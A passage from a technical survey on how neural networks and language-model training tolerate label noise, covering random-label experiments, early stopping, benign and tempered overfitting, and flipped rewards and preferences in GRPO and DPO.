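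| Data set | Random labels per clean label (α) | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer residual | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer residual | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

A random label is sometimes correct. With ten classes and α = 100, 11 of every 101 labels are correct on average, and each of the nine wrong classes gets 10. So 89% of the labels are wrong, but the correct class is the most common.

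This is the multi-class form of the one-half threshold. Suppose there are K classes and noise replaces the true label with probability η, choosing each wrong class equally often. The correct class stays the most common if 1 − η exceeds η/(K − 1), which means

η < (K − 1)/K.

The threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. With K classes, a classifier with clean error c has noisy error η + (1 − Kη/(K − 1))c, which reduces to the earlier identity when K = 2. In Rolnick and colleagues' design, the coefficient of c is 1/(1 + α).

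With two classes, the number of examples needed grew with the inverse square of this factor, and the experiments roughly fit the same rule. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals were 22,000 and 510,000 examples, a ratio of 23. The inverse-square rule predicts 21.5.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the robustness to label noise partly to averaging. Within a batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches improved accuracy on noisy data. In a simulation of an infinite batch, which trained on the average loss, accuracy did not fall as the noise level α grew.

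Their design also made memorising difficult because most of the randomly labelled examples were repeated images. An MNIST image could appear once with its correct label and 100 times with random ones, and no network can fit contradictory labels for the same image. On a smaller set, however, they got essentially the same accuracy with new images instead of repeats. They also kept the number of correct labels fixed, whereas Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones. For the same total number of examples, clean labels always gave better results.

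The wrong labels need not be spread evenly across classes. At α = 20, Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong class more and more common, and accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that class was almost as common as the correct one.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, given unlimited data, some networks reach the lowest possible error at any uniform flip rate below (K − 1)/K. The proof assumes that the training method is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the true class probabilities as the data grow. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent reaches this error, or how many examples and steps it would need.

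### Stopping before the network fits the flips

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) analyses gradient descent on the squared loss, applied to the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The inputs have length 1 and form K tight clusters, and all points in a cluster have the same true label. An adversary may change up to a share ρ of the labels in each cluster.

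Suppose first that all the points in a cluster are identical. The network must give them the same output, so it cannot memorise their individual labels. The squared loss is lowest when that output equals the points' average label. With labels ±1, this average has the correct sign for any ρ below one half.

If the points in a cluster differ slightly, the network can eventually fit the flipped labels, but this takes much longer because it has to amplify tiny differences between inputs. While the network is almost linear in its weights, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of how strongly the outputs respond in that direction. If the response to differences within a cluster is a tenth of the response to differences between clusters, fitting the flipped labels takes about 100 times as many steps.

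By the theorem, the network predicts the true label of every point near a cluster centre after a number of steps that is at most of order K when the clusters are well spread. The required width depends on K and on how distinct the centres are, but not on the number of examples. The clusters must be very tight. For ten well-spread clusters and labels ±1, their radius can be at most about 0.02, ignoring constants. By comparison, random inputs of length 1 are typically about 1.4 apart.

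The theorem permits a share of up to δ/8 wrong labels in each cluster, where δ is the smallest gap between the numerical values assigned to the classes. With labels ±1, this is 25%, half the limit suggested by the averaging argument. With ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, the limit is only 2.8%, compared with the 89% that Rolnick and colleagues' networks tolerated. Part of the difference is that the theorem uses a single output for all classes, so a few labels from the far end of the scale can shift a cluster's average to the wrong class.

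Li and colleagues also proved that fitting flipped labels requires moving the weights far from their random initial values. If two points with opposite labels are a distance r apart, the hidden weights must move by an amount of order 1/r to fit both. When the clusters are tight, a network whose training is stopped early stays much closer to its initial weights.

In their experiments, early stopping worked well beyond these conditions. They gave half of the MNIST training images random labels, which made about 45% of the labels wrong. After 200 passes over the data, a network with 4.8 million weights fitted nearly all the labels, and its test accuracy had dropped. When they stopped training after a few passes, test accuracy stayed high, and the network predicted the true labels of almost all its training images, including the mislabeled ones.

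If the flips are uniform, a validation set with noisy labels is good enough for deciding when to stop training, because the network with the lowest expected error on noisy labels also has the lowest error on clean labels.

### Fitting every flip without harm

Sometimes there is no need to stop. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that a network can fit every flipped label and still have almost no clean error. Each input in their setting is a vector with p coordinates,

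x = y*μ + z,

where y* is the true label, μ is a fixed signal vector and z is random noise. In the simplest case, the coordinates of z are independent Gaussians with variance 1.

The linear classifier from Nagarajan and Kolter's example can also do this, because its weight vector w, the average of y_i x_i, contains a copy of every training point's noise. With n = 1,000 examples, p = 10 million, a signal with squared length 1,000 and a flip rate of 10%, y·⟨w, x⟩ has the following values.

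- On a training point with a flipped label, it is about 10,000 − 800 = 9,200. The point's own noise contributes p/n = 10,000, and the signal contributes −(1 − 2η)‖μ‖² = −800. The classifier therefore fits the flipped label.
- On a new point with its true label, it is about 800, give or take 100. The classifier is almost always right, because the new point's noise is nearly perpendicular to everything in w.

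The classifier thus fits each flipped label using a direction that new points hardly ever share. It can fit these labels only if p/n is well above ‖μ‖², and it can predict the true labels of new points only if ‖μ‖² is well above √(p/n), the typical size of the noise on a new point.

Frei and colleagues extend this to two-layer networks of any width with a smoothed leaky ReLU, trained on the logistic loss until they fit every label. The clean error is at most

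2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)),

where C is a large unspecified constant. When the noise is Gaussian and the flips are uniform, no method can do better, apart from the constants.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the flipped examples don't dominate training. The logistic loss gives more weight to examples that the network fits badly, and early in training those are often the flipped ones. Frei and colleagues show that the weights of any two examples always stay within a constant factor of each other, because the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the network can fit each of them almost separately. Their bound on that factor is at least 16, which limits the argument to flip rates of a few per cent at most. The argument still works if an adversary concentrates the flips on certain inputs, as long as the average flip rate is low enough.

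The theorem also requires p to be at least of order n² log n and n‖μ‖². Because of the second condition, the theorem barely overlaps with the margin guarantees. If we rescale the inputs to length 1, their typical distance from the true boundary is about ‖μ‖/√p, which must be below 1/√n under this condition. At a distance of 0.1, the theorem therefore covers at most about 100 examples. In Zhang, Lee and colleagues' guarantee for flipped labels, the margin stays fixed while the number of examples grows.

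### When memorised flips do damage

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. For that many images, the theorem would require more than 2.5 billion numbers per image, so memorising unsurprisingly raised the test error in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' experiments. Frei and colleagues leave open whether overfitting can be harmless for a network when there are more examples than input dimensions. They cite a proof that in one dimension, rules that fit every label locally cannot reach the lowest error.

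The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point, so it fits every training label. Wherever neighbouring points have the same true label, its error on clean labels equals the flip rate. Researchers call this kind of overfitting tempered because the error settles above the best possible level but below that of guessing. According to *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), networks that fit noisy labels usually overfit in this way in experiments.

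Madhow and Wang ask how much a network's accuracy depends on gradient descent. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D drawn uniformly at random from all such networks that have bounded weights and fit the training data. This sampling is infeasible in practice, but comparing two volumes in weight space gives a bound on the network's error.

A network with error t fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)^n, so the networks with error at least t that fit the data take up at most about e^(−tn) of the space. If a narrow network of width w also fits, the wide network can contain it with the extra units switched off. This constrains only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights, and the rest can take any value. Once tn is well above wWD, the networks built this way take up far more of the space than the inaccurate ones, so the error is at most about wWD/n, up to logarithmic factors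 and the narrow network's depth.

Flipped labels add to this bound because the narrow network needs extra units to memorise them. If a share η of the labels is wrong, even if an adversary chooses which ones, the extra error is about Wη. For W = 100 and η = 0.1%, this is 10%, which is 100 times the error of the nearest-neighbour rule. For the same W, the bound is useless above a flip rate of 1%. The bound also grows slowly with n, so it holds only for a suitable range of sample sizes. Madhow and Wang prove it for real-valued outputs and derive similar rates for classification.

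The table compares the conditions for labels ±1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Flip rate | Data | Learner | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lee and colleagues | Uniform, any η < 1/2 | Constant margin | Kernel learner, then BoostNet | At most ε |
| Priebe and colleagues | Uniform, any η < 1/2 | Unlimited | Any consistent network | Lowest possible |
| Li and colleagues | At most 1/4 in each cluster | Tight, distinct clusters | Gradient descent, stopped early | 0 near cluster centres |
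| Frei and colleagues | A few per cent at most, on average | Two classes, p above n² | Gradient descent until it fits every label | exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/p) |
| Madhow and Wang | Below 1/W | A narrow network fits the true labels | Random network that fits every label | Wη |

None of these results shows that ordinary gradient descent tolerates every flip rate below one half on all data with a constant margin.

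### Randomly flipped rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, and a checker labels each one right or wrong. GRPO, a common training method, then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Some of these labels are wrong, for instance when the tests for a program miss a bug.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a checker that rejects right answers with probability FN and accepts wrong ones with probability FP, independently each time. A right answer then earns a higher average reward than a wrong one by

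J = 1 − FN − FP,

which is 1 − 2η if both rates equal η. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share of wrong answers falls to zero whenever J is positive, stays where it is at J = 0, and rises to one when J is negative.

An experiment tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with rewards corrupted at different rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, so learning did stop at J = 0, where the signal vanishes.

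Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects only the speed of learning, and estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5. Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. With perfect rewards, the share of wrong answers eventually falls like 1/t², where t is training time, but if the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the share falls only like 1/t. With both error rates at 25% and half of the answers wrong at the start, reaching 1% wrong answers takes nearly five times as many steps as with perfect rewards, and reaching 0.01% takes more than 40 times as many.

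Noise can also change the final result if training penalizes moving away from the original model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that reward errors shrink the learning signal by the same factor, 1 − FN − FP, but not the penalty, so training settles on a worse model. The paper estimates the two error rates and corrects the rewards for them, much as the corrected loss does for labels. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

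### Randomly flipped preferences

Other training data record which of two answers a person preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, and a flipped label swaps the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version of DPO whose loss is constructed in much the same way as the corrected losses for classification, so using it also requires knowing the flip rate.

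Several newer methods instead assess each pair separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on flipped preferences with one trained by plain DPO on the original labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% at a flip rate of 10% to 34.5% at 30%. The reweighted loss won 53.4% of comparisons at 10% and 55.1% at 30%. It therefore beat even plain DPO trained without flips, so part of its advantage is probably unrelated to noise.

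The same caution applies to *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or a tie. It had the highest win rate of the methods compared at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. But according to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, so finding the flips is unlikely to explain its success.

These experiments flip at most 30% of the labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped up to 50% of the labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. At 50% these labels carry no information, and the win rates of both versions of the method fell. But one version's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly, so test accuracy alone would not have shown the loss of signal. The paper attributes the rise to the noise reducing overfitting.

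### Errors that follow a pattern

All these thresholds assume that errors average out. But a checker with a wrong reference answer to a question always rejects correct answers and rewards the wrong one, so J is negative for that question however accurate the checker is on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly lets the flip rate of preference labels vary between pairs. Its loss gives no weight to pairs with an estimated flip rate of one half and can reverse the labels of pairs with a higher rate, but this helps only if the estimates are good.

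*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong reference answers in mathematics. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "incorrect" answers were correct. When they removed these and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

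The wrong answers came from the same model before training, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. Its reward was 149% higher on them than on the correct answers. Such errors reinforce one another across questions instead of cancelling out as random labels in a batch do.

Zhu and Kang found that correcting for the average error rate did not help when half of the reference answers were wrong. They tested five improved training methods, including a reward correction that was given the true error rates. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO on clean data. Some of that gap may come from having fewer correct answers to learn from. Lv and colleagues had reported large gains with 40% of rewards flipped at random, but Zhu and Kang object that real checkers follow fixed rules and don't make random errors.

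Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than the same models trained on the originals, and the reward correction again brought no consistent gain.

*Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training image classifiers without assuming how the label errors arise. The method computes a margin, the network's confidence in the given label minus its confidence in the best alternative, and gives less weight to examples where this margin is low. On CIFAR-100 with 40% human labelling errors, the margin was mostly positive for correct labels and negative for wrong ones. Adding the method to five existing losses improved accuracy by up to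 3.39%. However, its theoretical bound includes a term for how far the noisy data differ from the clean data, and collecting more data with the same kind of errors does not shrink that term.
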